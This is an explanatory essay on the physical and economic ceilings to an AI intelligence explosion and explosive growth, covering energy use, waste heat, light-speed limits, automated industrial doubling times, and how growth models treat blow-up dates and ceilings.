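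Statisticians have also proved lower limits on the data needed to reach a given accuracy on broad classes of problems. For any method, the avoidable error in the worst case shrinks no faster than N^-r, where N is the number of examples and r depends on the class. Cutting the error tenfold takes 100 times as many examples if r is 0.5, and 10,000 times as many if r is 0.25. Jafari and colleagues use this result to derive a limit on how much growth extra data can produce. But the result concerns the hardest problems in each class, and far fewer examples may be enough when a problem is known to have a simple structure.

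### Which ceiling comes first

Ord lists six kinds of ceiling that could stop an intelligence explosion:

- **Intelligence itself.** A perfect reasoner would still need experiments, could lose a game that was stacked against it, and would find some predictions intractable.
- **Intelligence per unit of resources.** The best possible hardware and software could do only so much with the energy and matter of one solar system.
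- **The type of hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- **The type of algorithm.** The best possible neural network may make much poorer use of computing than some other design.
- **Training data.** The data that labs have, or could collect during the explosion, may lack a lot of information, such as skills that people cannot put into words.
- **Earlier limits.** Weaknesses in the AI that starts the process may stop it before it reaches any of the other ceilings.

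An intelligence explosion could stop far below the limits of intelligence itself. Ord observes that people sometimes assume it would continue to those limits, and so treat the resulting system as all-knowing or perfectly rational. Explosions that began with different kinds of AI could also end at different levels.

The standard equation cannot represent such a stop. If ideas get harder to find, growth in the equation slows, but A still eventually passes every level. Ord regards this as a by-product of the simple formula. In a real system, growing size or complexity could create new difficulties that cancel out each gain, stopping progress while the system is still far from optimal.

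Some of these ceilings may be temporary. A system that had reached the limits of neural networks or silicon chips could start improving again if it or its operators found a better technology. Because new hardware takes a long time to build, the explosion could come in bursts with long pauses between them.

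## Energy, heat and matter as limits on output

Physical goods such as steel and wheat take energy and materials to produce, even with better software and faster chips. A factory may use less of both for each item, but it cannot use none, so infinite physical output would need infinite energy. The energy available is finite but far above present use, so output could still grow enormously. At explosive growth rates, it could reach the energy limit within decades.

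### From present energy use to the Sun's whole output

The world uses about 633 exajoules of energy a year, according to *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026). That is an average of 20 terawatts (trillion watts). Earth intercepts about 173,000 terawatts of sunlight, nearly 9,000 times what the world uses. The Sun's total output is about 19 trillion times present use.

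Steady percentage growth covers such multiples quickly:

years needed = ln(multiple)/ln(1 + yearly growth rate)

If energy use grew by 30% a year, the threshold economists often use for explosive growth, it would match all the sunlight reaching Earth in 35 years and the Sun's total output in 117. In *Limits to economic growth* (2022), the physicist Thomas Murphy assumes growth of 2.3% a year, which is close to the past century's average and multiplies energy use tenfold every hundred years. At that rate, energy use would reach the same levels in about 400 and 1,300 years. Murphy uses these figures to show that extrapolating past growth is absurd, and does not expect energy use to reach either level.

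Output can grow faster than energy use because the economy keeps getting more efficient. Murphy finds that the energy used per dollar of world output has fallen by about 1.1% a year. If output grew by 30% a year, energy use would eventually match the sunlight reaching Earth, and a continued 1.1% annual decline in energy per dollar would delay that by only a year and a half. Even a sudden thousandfold gain in efficiency would delay it by only 26 years.

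Hyperbolic growth reaches these limits only just before its blow-up date. Suppose energy use followed the standard equation with p = 2 and initially grew at 3% a year, so that it became infinite after 33 years. It would pass the sunlight reaching Earth about a day and a half before the blow-up date, and the Sun's total output about 55 millionths of a second before.

### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Coal, oil and nuclear fuel release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel, and Earth has to get warmer to radiate the extra heat into space. This warming limits activity on Earth even if the energy supply is unlimited.

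At present the effect is tiny. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put it at about 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 for the greenhouse gases people have added. They calculate the warming from a balance between incoming and outgoing heat. With their values for Earth, the formula becomes

warming in °C = 288 × [(1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1]

Q is waste heat in watts per square metre, 238 is the sunlight Earth absorbs in the same units, and 288 is the average surface temperature in kelvin. The fourth root appears because a warm body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. Waste heat equal to a tenth of the absorbed sunlight would warm the surface by about 7 °C.

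Balbi and Lingam use two danger points based on earlier research. A rapid warming of 6 °C might be enough to make global biodiversity collapse, and at about 42 °C Earth could begin to lose its water to space. Earlier work proposed a limit of 12 °C of warming, at which heat stress could make large parts of the planet uninhabitable for placental mammals, including people. Balbi and Lingam think that limit may be too high because it ignores how species depend on one another. The table shows when energy use would heat Earth to each of these levels, with the 12 °C limit included for comparison, if energy use started from 20 terawatts and all came from sources that add heat.

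| Level | Energy use, terawatts | Years at 2.3% growth | Years at 30% growth | Years if use doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C of warming from waste heat | 1,700 | 195 | 17 | 6 |
| 6 °C | 10,400 | 275 | 24 | 9 |
| 12 °C | 21,500 | 307 | 27 | 10 |
| 42 °C | 88,000 | 369 | 32 | 12 |
| All the sunlight Earth intercepts | 173,000 | 399 | 35 | 13 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10^14 | 1,345 | 117 | 44 |

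This simple formula agrees fairly well with more detailed work. For industrial regions in 2100, it gives 0.36 °C of warming, where a climate simulation gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C. It leaves out changes the warming would cause, such as extra water vapour in the air, so the real dates would probably come sooner. The dates depend much more on the growth rate than on the danger point. Balbi and Lingam conclude that if energy use grows by 1% a year or more, an Earth-like planet stops being habitable less than 1,000 years after the growth begins. On Earth, that growth began around 1800.

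Solar power adds less heat than nuclear power, because the ground would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway. Earth reflects about 30% of the light that reaches it, so a perfectly black, perfectly efficient panel adds 0.3 joules of heat for each joule it supplies. Real panels need several times the area for the same power and can add several times as much heat. If perfect panels covered the whole planet, Earth would warm by about 27 °C, compared with 71 °C if the same power came from nuclear fuel. Power beamed down from space would heat the planet as nuclear power does.

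Heat would also stop growth on Earth well before fusion fuel ran out. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the deuterium in the oceans could power the world at today's rate of energy use for 25 billion years. If energy use grew by 30% a year, the deuterium would last 86 years, but heat would make the planet uninhabitable more than half a century before it ran out.

Nachtrieb and Smith also give a more alarming estimate, that waste heat could bring Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years. They assume that the world's total energy use grows by 15% a year, the recent growth rate of power use in data centres. But data centres use only about 1.5% of the world's electricity, and if their power use alone kept growing at that rate, boiling would be just over a century away. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) points out that Earth would become too hot for people to survive before it boiled.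 If total energy use grew by 15% a year, warming would reach 12 °C after 47 years.

*On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) argues that heat and other thermodynamic limits prevent AI from causing any explosive growth. The argument is that when machines become more efficient, people use them more, so total energy use rises anyway. Even if that is right, the table does not support the paper's conclusion. Energy use could grow by 30% a year for 17 years, to about 85 times its present level, before waste heat added one degree. Carbon dioxide would become a serious problem much sooner if the energy came from fossil fuels, but that limit applies only to those fuels.

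### Growth at the speed of light

Factories in space could use more sunlight and would not heat Earth, but their energy supply would still be subject to Sandberg's cubic limit. After t years, a civilisation spreading from Earth fills at most a sphere with a radius of t light-years. If stars are spread evenly, the energy within reach therefore grows at most in proportion to t³.

In cubic growth, the annual growth rate is 3 divided by the number of years since expansion began. It is 3% after a century, 0.3% after a thousand years and 0.03% after ten thousand. Each doubling takes 26% longer than the one before, whereas in hyperbolic growth each takes a fixed percentage less time. In the standard equation, p falls to two-thirds, however strong the feedback loop was on Earth.

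Exponential growth becomes impossible once the frontier would have to move faster than light. The volume has to grow at the same percentage rate as energy use, and the radius at a third of that rate, so the frontier has to speed up as the sphere gets larger. At 30% growth a year, it would have to move at the speed of light when the radius is only 11 light-years. By Nachtrieb and Smith's formula, this would happen 129 years from now, 12 years after energy use matched the Sun's output. At 2.3% growth, it would happen in about 1,800 years, at a radius of 132 light-years.

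The speed of light limits hyperbolic growth at even shorter distances. In the last eight minutes of the 33-year example, energy use would rise from about two million times its starting level to infinity. In that time, a signal sent from Earth would only just reach the Sun.

Even cubic growth is optimistic. Most stars in the Milky Way lie in a fairly thin disc, so once the frontier passed the top and bottom of the disc, the number of stars within reach would grow only with the square of time. The expansion of the universe is also carrying distant galaxies away. If that expansion keeps accelerating, most of them will stay out of reach for ever, which will limit total output as well as how fast it can grow.

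### How fast automated industry could double

These limits would matter this century only if industry could grow far faster than it does now. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, estimated how fast a fully automated economy could grow if it put all its output into making more of itself. He used US government tables that show what each of 398 industries buys from the others, together with figures on how much equipment each industry needs and how quickly that equipment wears out.

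Binder assumed that machines do all the work but that technology does not otherwise improve. The economy could then double in about a year, or about two years if people consumed a moderate share of the output. He says this is in line with other estimates that assume full automation, including the one in *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025).

The cost of robots and chips hardly slows his economy's growth. A humanoid robot that costs $30,000 and does work worth $30 an hour almost around the clock pays for itself in six weeks. The cost of the computing to run it is much less certain, because estimates of how much computing it takes to match a human brain vary by a factor of ten thousand. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much as he assumes, the economy still doubles in just over two years.

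Binder also tested some physical obstacles:

- **Ores.** Mines would have to dig poorer deposits, which for copper and nickel might need two or three times as much equipment. This lowers the growth rate by only about two percentage points, from roughly 79% a year.
- **Oil.** Building enough capital for a fourfold larger economy would use up most of the remaining oil, so industry would have to switch to other energy.
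- **Construction.** Most factories take one to two years to build. Binder thinks robots working day and night could finish in three to six months.
- **The starting point.** The present US economy has too many services and too little mining and heavy industry to grow this fast, and reorganising it would take several years.

*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* estimates that using equipment more efficiently and adopting the best production methods from past decades would shorten the doubling time to between four and eight months.

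*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* then examines how far new technology could shorten the doubling time. Energy is the tightest constraint, because an energy system has to supply the energy to build its own copy. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and supplies 10 a day, it takes ten days to supply the energy used to make it. A field of such panels could grow by at most 10% a day and would need about a week to double, even if nothing else limited its growth. With today's solar technology, switching the economy from fossil fuels to solar electricity would lengthen Binder's estimate of the doubling time from about 7 months to 17.

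Binder therefore designed a panel that only has to last a year, a thin plastic film that robots would unroll on the ground. The energy system, including storage, power lines and the factories that make it all, could double in ten days to a month. He has not shown that the whole economy could grow that fast, and he thinks robots, vehicles and chips might limit it more than energy does because they need longer supply chains. The design also relies on solar cells and battery parts that nobody yet makes at scale.

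If these panels covered all the land on Earth, they would supply about 6,000 terawatts, 300 times the world's present energy use. Energy use would reach that level after only eight doublings, and some materials would run short earlier. At 100 terawatts, the panels would need more iodine and caesium than known reserves contain, though seawater holds much more iodine and other designs might not need caesium. Tin would become scarce at around 1,000 terawatts.

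None of these doubling times leads to infinity. Better technology could shorten each doubling for a while, but not below the minimum set by energy payback. In the table above, an industrial base that doubled its energy use every year would take nine years to warm Earth by 6 °C and thirteen to use energy as fast as Earth receives it from the sun.

A post introducing a Forethought podcast with Binder says his analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood." A reader of Part 1 asked who would buy a new car every other day. Another reader replied that governments in an arms race, or people trying to remake the world, could use any amount of output. The growth rate Binder calculates is a maximum, which an economy reaches only if its owners keep reinvesting almost everything.

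### The first shortages

AI companies and robot makers will run short of other things long before they run short of sunlight. Data centres compete for electricity from strained grids. Nachtrieb and Smith expect that if prices rise, AI services will become less profitable and companies will build more slowly. Chips may be the next constraint, because the most advanced ones require lithography machines that are hard to produce quickly. Binder doubts that chips would hold back a mature robot economy for long, because they are a small part of the equipment it needs and factories could offset long waits by producing more of them. Readers of his series disagreed, and he had not yet studied chip production separately.

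Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* puts production of humanoid robots at about 16,000 in 2025, doubling every six months. The supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a robot's joints move accurately, currently limits production to about 500,000 a year. If production kept doubling at that rate, it would reach the limit in about two and a half years, though Epoch AI expects the limit to rise as suppliers expand.

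Companies can relieve all of these shortages by building more power stations and factories. The shortages affect when rapid growth could start and how fast it would be, but have little bearing on how far it could go.

### Can value keep growing without more energy and matter?

Economists measure output by what people pay for it, adjusted for inflation, not by its weight or the energy it took to make. A good film can be worth more than a bad one made with the same cameras. So output might keep growing after energy use stops growing, which economists call decoupling. Some decoupling already happens. In Murphy's figures, world output grows by about 3% a year, 2% from using more energy and 1% from getting more value out of each unit.

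Murphy gives two reasons why this cannot continue forever. The first is that efficiency has limits. Electric motors already turn 80% to 90% of their electricity into motion, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the maximum possible efficiency for white light. He expects efficiency to improve less than tenfold in most uses. Computing has much more room to improve, since today's chips use far more energy than Landauer's limit, the minimum needed to erase a bit, but it is only one part of the economy.

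His second reason concerns prices. Suppose the supply of energy and materials stops growing when physical goods make up half of the economy, while total output keeps rising tenfold every century. Physical goods would make up 5% of the economy after a hundred years and 0.5% after two hundred. Food, energy and materials would be almost free, even though nobody can live without them and their supply is fixed. Murphy thinks this is impossible, because one person could buy the whole supply and raise the price. He concludes that physical goods will always keep some minimum share of the economy, and that once they reach it, output will stop growing too.

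Air is a counterexample to part of this argument. Everyone needs it and nobody can make more of it, yet it is free because there is enough for everyone. A vital good becomes expensive only if people want more of it than there is or if someone controls the supply. If the population were stable and farms grew more than it could eat, food could become a tiny share of spending. Energy is different because computers and robots could always use more, so people would keep competing for it however rich they became.

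The minimum share also matters more than Murphy suggests. In his example it is 25%, a figure he calls arbitrary, and output can then only double after physical growth ends. If the minimum is 1%, output can rise fiftyfold, and if it is 0.01%, five thousandfold. Output stops growing in all three cases, but a five-thousandfold rise would be a far larger change than the industrial revolution has been so far. How low the share can go depends on how well other goods can replace physical ones, the same kind of bottleneck that limits output in models of an automated economy. Nobody has measured how well they could do so in an economy so different from today's.

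Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, makes the case with larger numbers in *This Can't Go On* (2021). At 2% growth a year, the world economy would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size in 8,200 years. The galaxy contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies as large as today's. At 30% growth a year, the economy would reach that size in about 620 years.

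Some readers objected that people could keep improving the quality of life through creativity without using more materials. Karnofsky responded in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. He thinks such an economy would require transforming human life so radically that nobody should expect it just because growth has been steady for a couple of centuries, though he does not claim it is strictly impossible.

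The objection is right that value does not come in a fixed amount per atom. It depends on how the atoms are arranged, and the possible arrangements are vast in number. A thousand on-off switches have about 10^301 possible settings, far more than the number of atoms in the galaxy. Growth would therefore not end for lack of new songs, designs or proofs.

But people also have to value the new arrangements enormously more than the old ones. In an economy 3 × 10^70 times as large as today's, somebody with a 10^-60 share would be about thirty billion times as rich as the whole world is today. It is hard to imagine what that share could buy that would be worth so much to anyone. There is also a general reason to expect a ceiling on value. If Bekenstein's limit on information holds, a region of finite size and energy has only finitely many distinguishable states. If the value of what happens there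 depends only on which state the region is in, one of those states must have the highest value. That ceiling could still be far above anything people can now imagine.

Creativity cannot produce infinite value by a finite date either, as long as each improvement adds a finite amount. Thinking of each new song or medicine takes energy, and the supply of energy is finite.

A single improvement can nevertheless seem infinitely valuable, depending on how economists compare two periods. One method is to calculate how much money people would need, at the old prices and with only the old goods on sale, to be as well off as they are now. Antibiotics were not on sale in 1830, so no sum at 1830 prices would be enough for somebody with an infection that only an antibiotic would cure. By this measure, the gain from a cheap packet of pills is infinite. Statisticians usually avoid the problem by comparing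 each year with the next, using goods on sale in both. The measured gain is then finite, although the pills help the patient just as much.

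## Why forecasters set the infinity aside, and when that is safe

Most forecasters who use equations with a blow-up date know that energy, matter and computing are finite. They expect the equations to fail, but think the part before the failure can still be informative. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson replies to critics who distrust growth models because they predict infinite output. He says every model applies only within bounds, and these models will stop applying before output becomes infinite, for instance when the economy reaches physical limits. He adds that some models of explosive growth never reach infinity.

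Chan and colleagues also expect their equation to fail. They write that r, the returns to research effort, must eventually drop below 1 as AI progress runs into computational and physical limits, and that it is uncertain how much progress is possible before then.

Ord sees nothing unusual in setting the infinity aside. Computer scientists classify problems using an imaginary machine with unlimited memory, and the classification is very useful even though every real computer has finite memory. A hyperbola might fit AI progress only briefly, but capability could rise by many orders of magnitude in that time. If the hyperbola predicted that rise better than an exponential and explained why progress was speeding up, he would call it a successful model.

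### Three ways to leave out the infinity

The simplest way to set the infinity aside is to stop the calculation at a threshold, so that the equation has to hold only until growth reaches it. Chan and colleagues stop when AI progress is ten times as fast as today, which happens after 17 months in their model. Their equation reaches infinity after 19 months. Davidson asks whether, before 2100, world output will grow by more than 30% a year, about ten times the present rate.

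Other forecasters add a ceiling, so that growth slows and stops at a finite level. They have to decide how high the ceiling is and how soon growth begins to slow, and there is little data on either.

A third approach keeps the infinity and treats its date as the end of the model's range. Ord compares this with physics, where an infinity often marks a place where the model must break down and new behaviour must begin. Roodman similarly interprets the infinity in his model of world output as a sign of instability. But the blow-up date is only the latest date at which the equation could fail, and the 1960 population formula failed more than thirty years before its own.

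### What a ceiling changes

Forecasters often justify ignoring the infinity by saying that everything important happens long before it. To test this, add a ceiling K to the standard equation with p = 2:

dA/dt = kA²(1 − A/K)

The factor in brackets is close to 1 when A is small, and falls to zero as A approaches K. If A starts at 1, it reaches any later level at a time t given by

kt = 1 − 1/A + (1/K) ln[A(K − 1)/(K − A)]

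The last term is the delay that the ceiling causes. Here k is 3% a year, as in the earlier example that becomes infinite after 33.3 years.

With a ceiling of 1,000,000, A reaches half the ceiling about three and a half hours after the original blow-up date, a difference of about 0.001%. With a ceiling of 10, it does so about eight months after, a difference of 2%. So the ceiling has little effect on when the main rise happens, but it determines whether A ends up at ten times or a million times its starting size.

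A low ceiling also limits how fast growth can get. With a ceiling of 10, the percentage growth rate peaks at 2.8 times its starting value. A forecaster who ignored this ceiling would get the date of the main rise nearly right but wrongly expect growth to become ten times as fast.

The date changes little because growth in this formula slows only near the ceiling. When A is 1,000 and the ceiling is 1,000,000, the factor in brackets reduces growth by 0.1%. In a real research field, progress might become harder much sooner.

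Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models this possibility. He measures capability x on a logarithmic scale, based on how much cheaper it has become to do a fixed set of tasks. In his examples, as x approaches a limit X, the productivity of research falls in proportion to

(1 − x/X)²

If the limit is a millionfold improvement, a thousandfold improvement is halfway there on a logarithmic scale. By then, research productivity has fallen to a quarter of its original value. The table shows the results when this factor replaces the one in the worked example.

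| Ceiling, start = 1 | Late slowdown: years to half the ceiling | Late slowdown: peak growth rate, start = 1 | Early slowdown: years to half the ceiling | Early slowdown: peak growth rate, start = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.0 | 2.8 | 65 | 1.02 |
| 100 | 34.2 | 25 | 72 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 33.5 | 250 | 55 | 11 |
| 1,000,000 | 33.3 | 250,000 | 40 | 2,800 |

If the slowdown starts early, a ceiling of 100 more than doubles the time to the main rise, and growth never becomes three times as fast as it was at the start. A forecaster therefore needs to know more than the ceiling's height to tell whether it is safe to ignore.

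Burtsev's scenarios all have the same ceiling but differ in how strongly better AI speeds up research. He places today's capability at 0 and the ceiling at 1, with artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. If better AI doesn't speed up research, AGI arrives after 24 years and superintelligence after 96. With the strongest speedup he considers, they arrive after 4.5 and 4.95 years. He took the 24 years from expert surveys and chose the other settings for illustration.

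In his model, an improvement leads to larger ones only while the feedback outweighs the growing difficulty of research. Near the limit, the difficulty rises without bound, so the acceleration stops before capability reaches it. With the strongest feedback, the acceleration stops about 87% of the way to the limit. In a weaker scenario, it stops at about 30%, well before AGI, but AGI still arrives 11 years earlier than without feedback.

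The limit in this model applies to one research approach, so a new AI architecture could raise it and restart the acceleration.

### How much room software has

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) models AI research with a ceiling. The model's settings include the speedup when AI first takes over the research, the value of r, the benefit of adding more researchers in parallel, and the distance to the limits of software.

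Nobody can measure that distance directly. In an online discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, one of its authors said he had asked various people how software could become more efficient than the human brain and how large they guessed the gains would be, and that others had then reviewed the results. He called these estimates "especially speculative" and agreed that the real uncertainty was much wider than the range in the simulations. He thought a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. Extending the range further downward would also make small ones more likely.

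It is also hard to know what a large software gain would mean in practice. Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold gain might provide 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. A lab that started with 30,000 AI systems at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, would then have 30 million superintelligent systems, each thinking 120 times as fast as a person.

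Forethought's summary of the paper gives a probability of about 60% that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. These gains are large but finite, so the forecasts do not require infinite software quality. They do depend on the guessed ceiling, and the paper describes its model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

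### How high a ceiling a threshold needs

Forecasters who stop at a threshold still need to consider the ceiling. For growth to become ten times as fast, A has to rise by an amount that depends on the growth exponent p.

| Growth exponent p | Level of A when growth is ten times as fast, no ceiling | Lowest ceiling that allows this, late slowdown | Lowest ceiling that allows this, early slowdown |
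|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 39 | 840 |
| 1.6 | 46 | 270 | 74,000 |
| 1.39 | 370 | 3,000 | 31 million |
| 1.1 | 10 billion | 290 billion | 10^29 |

The 19-month calculation uses an exponent of 1.39. With that exponent, if software could improve at most a millionfold, growth would peak at 96 times its starting rate if the slowdown came late, but at only 4 times if it came early. With an early slowdown, the tenfold acceleration that Chan and colleagues calculate would never happen, even though software could eventually improve a millionfold.

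An exponent close to 1 puts the blow-up date further away, which may seem more cautious, but it also requires the equation to hold over a much larger range of A. With an exponent of 1.1, A must rise ten-billion-fold before its percentage growth rate increases tenfold, so a forecaster has to assume that nothing else changes during that rise.

A limit on the growth rate could matter more than a ceiling on A. Suppose growth starts at 3% a year with p = 2, but the economy cannot grow faster than 20% a year. Growth reaches 20% after 28 years and then stays there. Output can still become enormous, but growth never passes Davidson's 30% threshold.

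Davidson lists several things that might limit growth in this way, including regulation, slow physical experiments, the transport of materials and the time people need to adapt. He puts the chance that such a bottleneck would prevent 30% annual growth at less than half, though he says he spent very little time on the question. His reasons include the huge incentive to remove bottlenecks and the possibility that it would be enough for one country to succeed. He also notes that bacteria can double in ten minutes under ideal conditions, so complex systems can grow much faster than 30% a year. This shows that physics allows such growth, but bacteria don't face regulation or depend on supply chains as an economy does.

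### When the infinity counts against a model

A critic can accept that nobody expects the infinity and still doubt the forecast, because the equation may fail long before it.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) makes an objection of this kind in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, arguing that the hypothesis rests on "undersupported growth assumptions". The hypothesis is that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. This does not require infinite intelligence, so removing the infinity does not answer his objection.

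He objects to inferring rapid improvement from improvement alone. Riley Harris's *Summary* of the paper describes a loop in which each self-improvement leaves a system better equipped to make the next. Like Good's argument, this description doesn't establish how large the gains will be or how fast they will come. An equation with p above 1 assumes they are large and fast enough for growth to accelerate. The estimates of r for AI research provide some evidence for this assumption, but they are uncertain and come from a period when people did most of the research.

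A forecast that stops before infinity still relies on much of the same extrapolation. Chan and colleagues say that researchers have tested models like theirs only against growth of a few percent a year. AI progress at ten times today's pace is far outside that range, and calculating when it will arrive adds no evidence that the equation still holds there.

Davidson considers a related objection, that 30% annual growth is far outside anything the world economy has experienced. He replies that the same argument would have failed before, since growth of 0.3% a year in 1400 and 3% in 1900 were each higher than any earlier rate. This is a good reason not to rule out 30%, but it is not evidence that growth will follow a particular equation as it rises to that rate.

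A model can also fail well before its threshold. World output already grows more slowly than models fitted to its long history, such as Roodman's, imply. Davidson built a version that keeps the acceleration but starts from the actual growth rate, which delays the predicted explosive growth by about forty years. In the worked example, a ceiling with a late slowdown changes the date by less than a year. Checking whether a model fits present growth can therefore matter much more than correcting the infinity at its end.

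Sometimes an infinity does reveal a problem with what a model implies about the present. Davidson discusses a model by the economist Pietro Peretto in which new companies keep growth exponential by spreading research more thinly. If a government banned new companies, output in the model would become infinite on a finite date. Davidson finds this implausible, because it implies that founding companies greatly reduces people's long-run welfare. Adding a distant ceiling would not fix the problem, because the ban would still cause a huge economic boom in the model. By contrast, adding a ceiling to the worked example removes the impossible result without changing what the model implies about the present.

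### Can forecasters see the slowdown coming?

People who distrust steep growth curves often point out that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve, or sigmoid, which rises steeply and then levels off. They consider a chart that only goes up incomplete, and think forecasters should at least guess where growth will end, because readers may otherwise plan as though it never will.

Defenders of simple growth curves reply that a model does not have to cover everything. Anyone working out where a thrown ball will land can treat gravity as constant, even though gravity weakens with height. Adding a guessed limit to a growth curve may make the forecast worse, because the guess could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

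A ball soon falls back to the ground, where constant gravity is a good approximation, but a growing quantity keeps moving towards levels where its equation may fail. If it follows a hyperbola, it passes all of those levels before a fixed date. Forecasters can leave out the exact ceiling, but they need some reason to think it is far enough above the levels they forecast.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) agrees that growth must end but argues that people usually expect the end too soon. For years, forecasters predicted that the growth of solar power was about to level off, but it didn't. United Nations forecasters repeatedly expected falling birth rates to flatten in some countries, but the rates kept falling.

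In the post's main example, a team at the Wharton business school predicted in early 2026 that growth in METR's time horizons, a measure of AI progress, would slow. The next AI system released did not fit the predicted curve. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) describes a fit of this kind, using an S-curve with three adjustable numbers, one of which sets the ceiling. The paper's explanation is that gains from larger models and more data had levelled off, and that improvements in reasoning had then kept overall progress going for a while.

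The worked example shows why such fits are unreliable. No existing measure of AI progress is precise enough to detect a late slowdown when A is still a thousandth of the ceiling, so the fitted ceiling would depend mostly on random errors in the data. An early slowdown would be easier to see, but a few slow years could also be a pause between two technologies.

Some trends do level off. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of airspeed records, which rose through several generations of engines and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. They stopped because ramjets had reached their limit and nobody had a strong enough reason to pay for something better. An engineer and an economist who understood these causes could have predicted the end of the trend better than someone who had only the curve.

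The post recommends Lindy's law for trends that nobody understands. Under this rule of thumb, a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Many people date the present period of rapid AI progress from 2019, so the rule gives a median of seven more years. The chance that the period ends within two years is then 2/(7 + 2), or 22%.

Lindy's law cannot support a hyperbola in the same way, because hyperbolic growth has to end before the date when its formula reaches infinity. In 1960 the population record went back almost 2,000 years, so the law would have given hyperbolic growth a median of about 2,000 more years, though the formula reached infinity in 67 years. The law would also have put the chance of the acceleration ending within eight years at about 0.4%, but the population's growth rate peaked in 1968. One example chosen with hindsight does not refute a rule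 about averages, but it shows how much the rule leaves out when a trend depends on something as changeable as how many children people have.

The post says that people who think AI will never reach some dangerous level have to explain why the trend will stop, using either a model of its causes or a reason to reject Lindy's law. People who expect steady exponential growth to become hyperbolic are also predicting a change in the trend, so they have to explain it too. A feedback loop in AI research could be a good reason to expect that change, but the argument has to rest on evidence about research, not just on the shape of the past curve.

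### Which conclusions survive a finite limit

To test whether a conclusion depends on the infinity, forecasters can lower the model's ceiling, make growth slow sooner, or set a minimum time for each round of improvement, and then see whether the conclusion changes.

| Conclusion | What happens when the limit is finite |
|---|---|
| Progress is faster now than it was last year | Unchanged, because it depends only on measurements |
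| Growth will become ten times as fast | True only if the ceiling is high enough and growth does not slow too soon |
| The main rise will happen around a certain date | Almost unchanged with a late slowdown, but an early one can delay it by decades |
| Growth is almost certain to become infinite | False with any ceiling |
| AI will reach the highest possible intelligence | Unsupported, because some other limit could stop it earlier |
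| The average outcome will be enormous | Depends almost entirely on the assumed ceiling |

The last row matters to anyone who compares policies by their average results. Suppose a simulation gives a 99% chance that output doubles and a 1% chance that it explodes. Without a ceiling, average output is infinite, however small the chance of an explosion. With a ceiling of 1,000 times present output, the average is about 12 times present output, and with a ceiling of a million times, it is about 10,000 times. In all three cases, the median result is a doubling and the chance of an explosion is 1%. A forecast that gives only the average therefore mostly reflects the forecaster's guess about the ceiling.
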